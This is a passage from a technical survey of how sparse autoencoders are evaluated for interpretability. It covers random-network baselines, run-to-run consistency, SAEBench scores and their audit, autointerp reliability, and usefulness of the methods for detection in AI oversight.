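Randomising the SAE tests how much its own training contributes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary TopK SAEs on networks with random weights. They made three random versions of each Pythia language model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first replaced every weight with noise of the same average and spread as the trained weights. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third used the network's weights from before training.

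In many settings, especially with larger models, the SAEs had similar autointerp scores and reconstruction measures whether the network was trained or random. In the smallest models, the random versions did noticeably worse, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that autointerp scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave the trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Autointerp scores for this control were close to chance, so the metric does detect some structure.

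That structure probably comes from the text. A random network still turns the same token into a similar activation each time, at least in its early layers, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on one word. A written description of that latent is accurate and easy to check, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the feature.

To look for a difference that the usual scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens:

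$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total firing strength that falls on token $v$, counted over the examples on which it fires most strongly. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy, $H$, of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents respond to more abstract properties. In random networks it was generally lower and showed no such rise.

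Entropy is useful here because it differed between the random and trained networks, while their autointerp scores were similar. It does not measure quality by itself, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on ordinary text, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. They note that earlier research on chess games found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts need not be rare in the input the way particular words are, so the input may contain less ready-made structure for a random network to pass on.

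### Measuring agreement between training runs

Training starts from random weights, so the same design trained twice on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found in a 2025 study that the overlap between such dictionaries was sometimes as low as 30%, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026).

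Any such percentage depends on what counts as the same latent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in comparing latents by cosine similarity and pairing them one to one. Its strict definition counts two latents as shared only if they are paired under both the encoder and the decoder weights, with a similarity above 0.7 in each, so a pair with a similarity of 0.69 is not shared.

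Song and colleagues avoid a cutoff by averaging the similarities. For two dictionaries with $m$ latents each, their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\sigma(i)}\right) \right| ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction from one run, $\mathbf{d}'_{\sigma(i)}$ is its partner from the other, and $\sigma$ is the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest total. The order of the latents and the lengths of their directions make no difference. If one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other learns (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the best pairing has similarities of 0.8 and 1, so the score is 0.9.

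Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents. TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent, with TopK reaching about 0.80. The researchers chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so this figure shows what is achievable but is weak evidence of how consistent SAEs already in use are. It does show that the low overlap in earlier work can be avoided.

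Common features were much more stable across training runs than rare ones. In two TopK runs, matched latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent averaged 0.96. More similar pairs also received more similar written descriptions. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10, the least similar pairs scored 1.7 and the most similar scored 8.3. An overseer looking for a rare behaviour may need the latents that are least likely to reappear in another training run.

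### How much agreement chance would give

PW-MCC does not correct for chance agreement, so it resembles the plain Rand index more than the adjusted one. Chance agreement depends on the number of dimensions and latents. In the 768-dimensional space of Pythia-160M, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have an absolute similarity of roughly 0.15 to a given direction. TopK's score of 0.80 is far above that level, but a score of 0.20 would be weak evidence of any agreement beyond chance.

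*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries on the same metric. It also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent. Five runs produce ten pairs, but one unusual run affects four of them, so the pairs don't count as ten independent experiments.

The study found that, with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of the decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training improved the agreement between directions, but measures of when the latents fired and what they did lagged behind.

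Korznikov and colleagues also found that after 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, against a final value of 0.86, although most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Two such SAEs with different starting points would reconstruct the activations well but share almost no directions. If they had the same starting point, they would look highly consistent before either had learned much, so a fair test of consistency needs a new starting point for every run.

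### Why a stable result can still be wrong

Clustering research suggests caution about relying on stability, even when it is well above chance. In *Clustering Stability and Ground Truth*, Amorim and Cardoso (2015) generated 540 data sets with known groups, covering 18 scenarios that differed in the number, balance and separation of the groups. They clustered each data set twice, giving almost no weight to one half of the points the first time and to the other half the second time. They compared the two results with each other and with the true groups.

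Across all the scenarios, stability had a correlation of 0.93 with agreement with the true groups, both measured with the adjusted Rand index. Within scenarios, the relationship mostly disappeared, with correlations between -0.30 and 0.22 in 14 of the 18. The data sets within a scenario were similar in difficulty, which would have weakened these correlations. Well-separated groups make results both stable and correct, which explains the strong overall correlation, but someone with a single data set can't use stability to tell whether a result is right.

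On average, the clusterings agreed with each other more than with the true groups in 17 of the 18 scenarios. In one scenario with three moderately separated groups, average agreement between clusterings (stability) was 0.65, and average agreement with the true groups was 0.39.

An algorithm can make the same mistake on every run if its objective favours it. In the earlier example of four points at the corners of a wide rectangle, k-means with several starting points picks the left/right split every time. The runs agree perfectly, but the adjusted Rand index against the labels is -0.5.

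SAEs can fail in the same way. In the absorption example, the dictionary that merged the dog and animal features had a lower sparsity penalty than the true one. If every run learned the merged dictionary, the PW-MCC between runs would be 1, but the same formula would give only 0.85 when comparing the merged dictionary with the true one. Song and colleagues warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still produce plausible but unfaithful explanations.

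There is evidence that consistency between runs is informative under favourable conditions. On artificial data with as many latents as true features, agreement between runs tracked agreement with the true features during training. A TopK SAE ended with a score of 0.97 against the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Two TopK SAEs will also provably learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct perfectly, their encoders can recover the active latents from any reconstruction, and the data contain enough combinations of features. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and nobody can check the last condition without knowing the features.

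### Why an unstable result can still be useful

Low consistency between runs can also be interpreted in more than one way. When Song and colleagues used SAEs with 160 latents to recover 80 true features, agreement with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, different runs could learn different but equally good matches for the same feature.

Sometimes the runs learn the same subspace but different directions within it. Suppose a network uses a plane to represent something, such as a set of concepts arranged in a circle. One run might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn (0.71, 0.71) and (-0.71, 0.71). The PW-MCC is 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane.

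Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in trained SAEs. The latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across runs. Discarding the unstable latents would lose little on average, but an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to how much it matters to miss a rare sign of misbehaviour.

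### Neurons as a baseline

A network's own neurons are a more demanding baseline than random directions. Beating a random dictionary shows that training the SAE achieved something, but the SAE may still be no improvement on the units the network already has. Neurons looked easy to beat in 2023. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric.

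Newer results make a much stronger case for neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a recent Qwen model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In each layer, they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of the network selected for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage when the alternatives were random text.

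That accuracy can't be compared directly with the 0.90 for Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs, because the studies used different models, descriptions and test passages. The sparsity result may not be typical. At the same 2.9% rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. A fair comparison would use the same layer, number of active units and procedure for writing and testing descriptions.

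Repeated training can't show whether neurons or SAEs are better. The neurons in a trained network are fixed, so they are perfectly consistent whether or not they mean anything. The comparison with random networks still applies to neurons, since a neuron with random weights might also respond to a few particular words and get a good description.

Descriptions of when a unit fires can miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated cases, the Gospel writer and the password cracker John the Ripper. An automated description of the text on which the neuron fires does not mention John.

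## Scores based on labels and written descriptions

Several of the most widely used scores for SAEs depend only on when a unit fires, as the description of the John neuron does. *SAEBench* has eight tests. One measures reconstruction, one measures absorption, and one tests whether a model can be made to forget hazardous biology without losing other knowledge. Researchers use the other five to judge whether latents match concepts that people recognise: sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), RAVEL and the autointerp score.

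### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can classify labelled text. *SAEBench* uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a review is positive, or whether a document is in French. For each task, a program takes these steps:

1. It runs the SAE on labelled texts of up to 128 tokens and averages each latent's firing strength over each text.
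2. It picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts that have the property and texts that don't.
3. It trains a classifier on those $k$ numbers with 4,000 texts and measures its accuracy on 1,000 others.

The test uses labels as its outside information. If the classifier is accurate with only one latent ($k = 1$), that latent nearly matches the label. All the SAEs did much better than individual entries of the activation, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A later version of the test, sae-probes, has 113 tasks and tunes the classifier more carefully.

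### Removing a concept with SCR and TPP

A latent can match a label even if the SAE also stores the property elsewhere. SCR and TPP check for this by setting latents to zero and measuring the effect on classifiers.

SCR needs labels for two properties. For example, researchers train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then find the $N$ latents that contribute most to predicting gender, set them to zero, and test the profession classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession:

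$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{removed}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If these are 65%, 80% and 95%, SCR is 0.5, because the removal closed half of the gap.

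TPP needs labels for several classes, such as five professions, and one classifier for each. Researchers remove the $N$ latents most important for one class and compare the damage to its classifier with the damage to the others:

$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) ,$$

where $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy without the latents chosen for class $i$. Suppose that removing the latents for any class lowers the accuracy of its own classifier from 95% to 65% and that of the others from 95% to 90%. TPP is then 0.30 - 0.05, or 0.25.

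Both tests are quick because they don't run the rest of the network. This also means they measure the effect on a classifier the researchers built, which may differ from the effect on the network's own output.

### Editing facts with RAVEL

RAVEL does use the network's output, along with outside facts about cities and Nobel laureates, such as a city's country, continent and language. In *SAEBench*'s example, researchers run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copy the firing strengths of some latents from Tokyo to Paris. They then put the edited activation back into the network and let it complete sentences about Paris. The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

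A program learns from 7,000 examples which latents to copy, and the result is tested on another 3,000. The final score averages two scores, one for changing the chosen fact and one for leaving the other facts unchanged. For comparison, a supervised method that learns its own directions from the labelled examples reached 0.87.

### Why autointerp fits neither category

The autointerp score requires no labels. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description. A second language model sees only the description and 14 new passages, and predicts which passages make the latent fire. Two of the 14 are among the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, two come from the other passages on which it fires, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

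The correct answers come from the latent's firing, as with an internal criterion. But the language models add knowledge of words and concepts that the SAE's training did not use, which is typical of an external criterion. Unlike with an ordinary external criterion, nobody chooses the concept in advance. In the library example, this is like reading the titles on a shelf, writing a sign for it, and checking whether someone else can use the sign to guess which other books belong there. The shelf of Polish books would pass easily, although it matched the subject codes poorly.

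A judge can also score high by always predicting "no". If none of the ten random passages make the latent fire, this judge is right on ten of 14 passages, or 71%. A typical SAE score of about 0.8 is only about nine percentage points higher.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that a low autointerp score can result from a bad description of a good latent. They skip the description and ask a judge to pick out which of five passages doesn't activate the latent, when the other four do. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and human judges averaged 65% on 56 latents. A language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human judges' scores. This is good evidence that a language model can replace people on this task, although the human judges were the researchers and the latents came from one small model.

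### Scores that depend only on when latents fire

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of all five scores, counting sae-probes separately. In one check, he shuffled the directions of an SAE's latents, so a latent for Arabic would still fire on Arabic text but might add the direction for football to the reconstruction. He also tested an SAE with random weights and a similar L0. The table gives the results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Some of these results come from shortened versions of the tests.

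| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | -0.002 | -0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made almost no difference to probing or autointerp because neither uses the directions. These scores therefore provide no evidence that turning a latent up or down will have the intended effect, though that may not matter to someone who only wants a detector. The random SAE scores 0.74 on both probing tests, which is a high baseline. Its autointerp score of 0.69 is close to what a judge would get by always predicting "no".

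### What SAEBench found

*SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on the same data in the same order. Their dictionaries have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranges from 20 to 1,000. The most discussed result concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes to each reconstruct the activation. This encourages the smallest dictionaries to learn general features.

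At the largest dictionary size and a typical L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction–sparsity curve would have rejected the design. Its advantage on the other metrics was smaller or absent in smaller dictionaries.

Two of the five wins depend on SCR and TPP, which did badly in Chanin's audit. The others carry different weight:

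- **Concept detection:** this claim rests on sparse probing and absorption, so it doesn't need SCR or TPP. The probing result is weak, however. An online summary of *SAEBench* calls Matryoshka only "near best" on it, and basic ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did better when the classifier could use only one latent. The lead on absorption is large, but that test covers only first letters.
- **Disentanglement:** this is the claim that different concepts have separate latents. It rests on SCR, TPP and RAVEL, so without the first two only RAVEL supports it.
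- **Improvement with size:** SCR generally rose with dictionary size for Matryoshka and fell for most other designs. Without SCR, the main support is that absorption got only slightly worse in larger Matryoshka dictionaries and much worse in the others.

Even without SCR and TPP, good reconstruction does not reliably predict the other scores. For example, Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than p-anneal SAEs but had consistently more absorption. P-anneal SAEs are trained with a sparsity penalty that approximates L0 more closely as training proceeds. The best L0 also depended on the test. RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, while a low L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret.

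### How large a difference has to be

To measure noise, Chanin ran every test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, for example, which texts are sampled and which latents autointerp describes. Any difference between the runs is therefore noise in the test.

Suppose the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, a difference must exceed 2.78 of these standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level:

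$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
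| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

For example, if one SAE scores 0.800 on sae-probes and another scores 0.805, the difference of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.008, so it is no reason to prefer the second. With SCR at 500 latents, even scores of 0.35 and 0.43 would be too close to tell apart. For TPP at 50 latents, the threshold is nearly as large as the average score. The table is only a rough guide, because averaging several runs lowers the threshold and the noise differs between SAEs by up to a factor of about two.

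The threshold also accounts for only one source of random variation. Retraining both SAEs would change the scores for other reasons, so a difference of 0.02 on sae-probes would show that one particular SAE scores higher, but not that its design is better.

### Correlation with known features

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Many of the features formed hierarchies, in which a specific feature could be present only when its general one was. The SAEs covered five designs and seven values of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, roughly enough for the most common quarter of the features.

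He measured the true quality of each SAE with the same formula as PW-MCC, but paired its latents with real features instead of with latents from another run. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Some probing tasks tested for a single feature. Others tested for combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", because a human concept may correspond to several features. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and true quality when the test used few, more or many latents.

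| Test | Latents used | Few | More | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | -0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65 | -0.15 | -0.64 |

Sparse probing is clearly the best of the three. Its top figure of 0.87 comes from probing for combinations of features with 16 latents, more than the one, two or five that *SAEBench* uses. With 16 latents, probing for single features was too easy, and nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy even though true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

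Probing was also worse at tracking how accurately the latents fire. For features the SAEs had room to learn, the correlation between probing scores and firing accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.51. This is probably because the classifier sets its own threshold, so a latent's score doesn't drop if it also fires weakly where its feature is absent. Such weak firing matters to anyone who wants to use the latent directly as a detector.

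At its usual setting of ten latents, SCR correlates fairly well with SAE quality (0.65), but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower, possibly because a good SAE stores gender in a few latents, so most of the 500 hold something else that the profession classifier needs. TPP had no correlation with quality at ten latents. It did at 100 and 500, but the correlations were even higher on features too rare for the SAEs to learn, where no relationship should exist.

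These results depend on the artificial data. On three variants with more common, rarer or more variable features, SCR's correlation at ten latents ranged from -0.10 to 0.90. The correlation for probing on single features with 16 latents ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so swapping a few ranks changes the correlation considerably. The figure of 0.87 is good evidence that probing can track quality, but it may not apply to a language model. Autointerp and RAVEL could not be tested this way because artificial features have no written descriptions and no network to edit.

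### Scores during training

Chanin also followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B, each with an L0 of 50 or 100. Scores on sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL rose during training. TPP scores fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR scores fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed ten.

He regards a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad test, since it would imply that less training gives a better SAE. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but training can make the features worse when L0 is too low, as it may have been for these four SAEs. The decline is therefore weaker evidence against SCR and TPP than their failures on artificial data.

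The same four SAEs can be used to test whether scores agree. Across pairs of scores that were not mostly noise, the average rank correlation was 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many dictionary sizes each training step used, it was 0.08. Even two versions of the same score, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, tended to rank these four in opposite orders, with a correlation of -0.4.

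Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the scores are bad, because the four variants might be about equally good. But researchers usually make this kind of comparison when they adjust a design. Chanin trained each variant three times and separated the effect of the variant from chance differences between runs and checkpoints. Only seven of 34 scores showed a reliable effect of the variant. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five.

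The audit's results support dropping SCR and TPP, preferring sae-probes to the original probing test, and training each design several times. Most of these results come from one language model, and the audit can't show that the remaining scores are correct on real networks.

### How the autointerp procedure affects the result

Chanin found little noise in the average autointerp score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found much more noise in the scores of individual latents. They scored about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description.

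Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods and the closest to the *SAEBench* version. Fuzzing, which tests whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones, was unreliable under every change. Simulation, which predicts the firing strength on each token, and purity, which checks whether the strongest firings all fit the description, were especially sensitive to the random draw.

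To measure stability, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in one latent's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that the change has no effect on the scores, and values below 0.5 are usually considered poor. For detection, rewording the description gave 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. Drawing new examples gave 0.18 and 0.07.

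The four procedural choices together accounted for more variation in scores than SAE design did, for every scoring method and both models. For detection on Apertus, the choice of text accounted for 50% of the variation and SAE design for 11%. Some of the effect of text is legitimate, since a latent for programming code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text.

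Both studies can be right because lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel in an average. Chanin's average over 1,000 latents therefore barely moved. For the same reason, SAE design can make a detectable difference to the mean even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation between individual scores. The problem is more serious for someone choosing particular latents. For most scoring methods, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, which is an average of 0.4 latents when choosing from 250.

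Before picking a latent for its high autointerp score, an overseer should therefore repeat the test with new examples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend this check and ask researchers to report the text, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions. Their study covers only reliability, so a score that passes this check could still be a poor measure of interpretability.

### A proposal for atomic interpretable units

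Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, an October paper, argue that researchers have accumulated scores without saying what a good dictionary is for. Their answer is that latents should serve as "atomic interpretable units", the basic items in an explanation of what a network did. Ideally, each latent would match one concept and each concept one latent. They derive five requirements from this:

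- Two latents should not represent the same concept.
- The dictionary should cover all the concepts.
- A latent should not mix unrelated concepts.
- Every latent should be in use.
- Only a few latents should fire on any input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

They also identify a weakness in autointerp. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both very rare, but its description covers only Socrates. If the test passages are a random sample of text, probably none will mention either, and the description will appear perfect. The *SAEBench* procedure avoids this by always including four passages on which the latent fires. But if Los Angeles accounts for a tenth of the firings, four passages chosen at random from those would include a mention of it only about a third of the time.

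In their alternative, DAME, a language model receives a latent's description and three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high activity, then ranks the passages by activity. Guessing would give the correct order one time in six. They applied DAME to latents from more than 600 SAEs and grouped the latents by dominance, the average share of total firing strength that a latent contributes. Average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant latents were also more likely to have nearly the same direction as another latent.

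A gap of 2.3 percentage points is small, and it did not appear in Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. It is still a useful warning, because averaging over latents gives a rare latent the same weight as one that contributes to almost every explanation. DAME could give a good latent a low score if its feature is simply present or absent, because a correct description would then give no reason to expect stronger firing in one passage than in another.

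The proposal also shares a problem with clustering. A one-to-one match is defined only once someone has fixed the list of concepts, including whether capital and lowercase "L" count as one concept or two. The five requirements are a sensible checklist, but anyone using them still has to say what the explanation is for.

### Testing latents against annotated images

With images, researchers can check whether a latent responds to a concept or only to something that often appears with it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained SAEs on two vision networks. They used photographs of birds with human annotations such as "striped belly", and photographs of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them.

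For each annotation, they looked for a latent, or a combination of up to three, that fired on the right images. They measured the match with F1 and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches. They then used an image generator to change one property at a time, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and checked the edited pictures by hand. Their response score is

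$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the latents for the added property fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the change for the removed property. If the latents for "spotted" go from firing on 20% of the images to 60%, and those for "solid" go from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7.

Both the match and the response score dropped sharply for untrained SAEs. Three older measures did not consistently separate trained from untrained SAEs, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score.

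The two new scores did not always agree. On the bird photographs, larger TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better up to 2,048 latents, but their response score peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs that matched the annotations better did not generally have higher response scores. A latent could match "spotted breast" by responding to a species that usually has one, and repainting the breast would then not change the latent's activation. In a safety setting, a latent could match a label for deception by responding to fiction, if most of the labelled examples come from fictional stories.

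Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, though the best size varied with the design and the images. They acknowledge that bad annotations would make both scores unreliable, since the response score depends on the latents chosen in the matching step.

### Whether the network represents the labelled concept

Researchers who score an SAE against labels assume that the network has a feature matching each label. If it doesn't, even a perfect SAE would score badly. Researchers can partly check this by training an ordinary classifier on the whole activation. If that classifier also fails, the low score is no evidence against the SAE. This problem may explain why Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared in the small Pythia-160M model. *SAEBench* suggests that small models represent professions and demographic groups less robustly.

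A classifier's success is limited evidence that a network has learned something, because classifiers can also succeed on untrained networks. On the sparse-probing tasks, a classifier using the whole activation was 94% accurate for a trained Pythia-1B and 84% accurate for the same network before training. The untrained network, like the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied, still passed on information about the words in the text, which the classifier could match to the labels. SAEs for the untrained network did much worse on sparse probing than SAEs for the trained one, so the test detects something learned, even if much of the classifier's accuracy comes from the words.

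The label sets differ in how likely the network is to need them. The assessments in this table are inferred from what each network learns to do.

| Labels | Does the network need the concept? | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human or programming language | Almost certainly, because it determines which words can come next | The SAE has probably split or mixed the feature |
| Gender in a biography | Yes, at least for choosing pronouns | The SAE may have split it, or the network may represent names and pronouns separately |
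| Profession, product category or news topic | Not necessarily as one feature | The network may combine narrower features, such as hospitals and patient care |
| First letter of a token | Yes for spelling, rarely for ordinary text | Absorption, or a feature that matters little to the network |
| Facts about cities and laureates | Yes, because the test uses facts the model completes accurately | The SAE mixes the facts, or the network stores them at another layer or token |
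| Markings on a bird | Uncertain, because few captions mention them | The network may lack the concept, unless a classifier on the whole activation succeeds |

RAVEL is the most likely of these tests to measure something the network uses, because the edit has to change the model's answer. The supervised method scored 0.87 and the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.71, so the network's facts can be separated better than this SAE separates them. For the bird markings, classifiers trained on whole activations did better than every SAE. The information was therefore in the activations, but no small group of latents captured it as well.

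Autointerp avoids the assumption because it derives each concept from the latent itself. A low score may instead mean that the latent has several meanings, that its meaning is hard to put into words, or that the examples happened to be unrepresentative.

Scores based on labels also test only a small fraction of a dictionary's latents. With 35 tasks and at most five latents per task, sparse probing uses at most 175 latents. In a dictionary of 65,536, at least 99.7% go untested, including any that respond to a behaviour nobody has thought to label.

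## Usefulness for oversight as the criterion

An overseer doesn't need every latent in a dictionary to be good. If a handful help catch a misbehaving model, the rest can stay unexplained. Testing usefulness directly avoids the problem of untested latents, but only if researchers state exactly what the method is useful for.

### What a claim of usefulness has to specify

As well as a task and an alternative to beat, the claim needs a user, who may be a person or an AI agent. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the methods that the user already has and $m$ the new one. If $Q$ is the result that the user gets on the task with a given set of methods, the usefulness of $m$ is

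$$U = Q(\mathcal{B} \cup \{m\}) - Q(\mathcal{B}) .$$

$U$ can be negative because the user has to decide which method to trust. Suppose a user's existing classifier scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the real task, while a new one built from latents scores 0.91 and 0.86. A user who goes by the validation scores will switch to the new classifier and score 0.03 lower on the real task, so $U$ is -0.03.

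Oversight tasks also differ in what the user knows at the start. Someone who wants to block requests for weapons recipes knows the concept and needs a detector. Someone who wants a model to stop flattering people also knows the concept, but needs to change the model's behavior. Someone who only suspects that a new model has a problem doesn't yet have a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that detection and steering take a concept as input, while discovery has to produce one.

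### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured usefulness for detection in almost exactly this way. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. The existing methods were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and the new method was logistic regression on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes.

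For each task, a program picked whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The researchers ran the selection with and without the SAE classifiers and compared the results.

They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor, because latents that match real concepts should leave less room for learning accidental patterns. They therefore tested four difficult conditions:

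- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Mislabelled data:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Shifted data:** eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

With plentiful, balanced data, the program chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, it chose one for up to 40 tasks, but the average score still did not improve. Validation data are misleading when the labels are wrong or the test texts are different, so in those conditions the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

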